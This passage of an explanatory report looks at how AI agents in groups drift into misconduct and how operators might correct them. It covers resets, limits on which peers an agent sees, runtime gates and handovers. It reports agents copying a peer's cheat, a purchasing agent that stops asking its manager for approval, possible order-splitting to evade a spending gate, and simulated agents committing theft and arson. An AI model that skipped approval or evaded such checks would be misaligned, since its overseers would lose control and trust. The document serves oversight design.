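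Copying fell from 96% to 68% when one line was added saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalized the teammate. The prospect of a penalty may explain some of the drop, since news of a fined peer also made some models more compliant in the environmental-purchasing experiment. Most agents still copied the cheat, which remained visible in the record. Vaid did not test removing it, although that would be an obvious next step for an operator.

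Another option is to limit which peers an agent can see, since Vaid found that cheating in the networks was far more common among agents with a cheating neighbor. If 5% of an agent's peers set a bad example at any given time, an agent that sees six random peers has a 26% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95⁶), while an agent that sees two has about a 10% chance. But an agent that sees fewer peers would also see fewer warnings and good examples. No experiment here removed neighbors from an agent that had already started cheating.

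### Why resetting one agent may fail

A reset agent goes back to the same peers, which can be enough to undo the reset. The majority-and-bias model can be used to estimate how many agents the company would have to reset together. Suppose the favored option in the earlier illustrative group, with β = 2 and h = 0.2, is asking for approval, and the group is stuck in the state where only about 6% of members ask.

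To free the group, the company has to raise the share that asks above the tipping point of 28.5%. Suppose it resets a share r of the agents at once, and that each reset agent first acts as it would in an evenly split group, asking for approval 69% of the time. The company then needs

0.69r + 0.063(1 − r) > 0.285

which gives an r of about 0.35, or 18 agents in a group of 50. At exactly that point the group could go either way, so the company would want to reset a few more.

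This figure is an inference from the model, not an experimental result, and it depends on what the reset agents do first.

| First action of a reset agent | Share of the group to reset at once |
|---|---|
| It always asks for approval | About 24% |
| It acts as if the group were evenly split | About 35% |
| It reads its peers' current practice and responds to it | No partial reset is enough |

If the company restarts 20 agents but leaves the shared folder as it was, they may all read the old notes before their first order. Archiving the notes before the restart would let the agents start from their own preference.

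In the model, a small change to every agent can also work better than a complete reset of a few. The group can get stuck only if h is below about 0.27. Raising an agent's h from 0.2 to 0.27 means that it is undecided when about 64% of its peers skip approval, rather than 60%. A reminder that raised every agent's h above that level would eventually free the group without erasing any agent's memory, though recovery would be slow if h were only just above it. Nobody has measured whether a reminder has this much effect.

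### Blocking the action

A runtime gate is a check in the software that carries out an agent's actions. It blocks forbidden actions no matter what the agent has come to believe, but it doesn't reset the agent.

*Emergence World* used simple gates in its simulated town. The software rejected any attempt to vote outside the town hall, regardless of the agent's reasons. Only written rules, however, prohibited theft and arson, and the tools for them still worked. Based on this difference, the study argues for stronger gates, but it did not run a world in which theft was blocked, so it did not measure their effect.

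For the purchasing agent, the ordering system could reject any order above $1,000 that lacks a code issued by the manager's own software for that order. It would also have to add up orders to the same supplier, to stop the agent from splitting a large order into several small ones. A drifted agent would still try to skip approval, but the attempts would fail, and the company could count them as another measure of drift.

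Gates work only for rules that software can check. No gate can make an agent choose a good supplier or keep its original manner. Gates also make exceptions harder, so if a pump fails at 2 a.m., the repair may have to wait until a manager wakes up.

### What a reset throws away

Ding and colleagues found some evidence of what an agent loses when its context is removed. They had three models continue a real coding session from various points and compared each model's next tool call with the original agent's. The models matched the original tool inputs more closely after reading the recent part of that session than after reading the same amount of text from an unrelated session. This advantage nearly vanished when the recent text concerned a different task, so it seems to come from details such as file names and error messages. The evidence is thin. Each model had only 11 to 17 usable comparisons,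 and the result was clear for only one model when unusable replies were counted as failures.

If those details are what matters, a handover can keep most of the benefit without including the transcript. The purchasing agent's successor needs the open orders, the suppliers' current prices and any promises the company has made, but not the reasoning that led its predecessor to stop asking for approval.

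Legitimate learning from peers is harder to preserve because it can look like drift. Suppose a peer's note correctly reported that management had raised the approval threshold to $5,000, but nobody updated the system prompt. After a fresh start, the agent would again ask for approval for a $3,000 order. The company's chart would show a successful reset, even though managers would be reviewing orders that no longer needed approval.

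To guard against this, the company could give the same test orders to the old agent and its replacement before switching. Where their decisions differ, a person can check whether the old agent had a good reason. If it did, the company should add the information behind that reason, along with its source, to the new agent's instructions so the next reset does not erase it.
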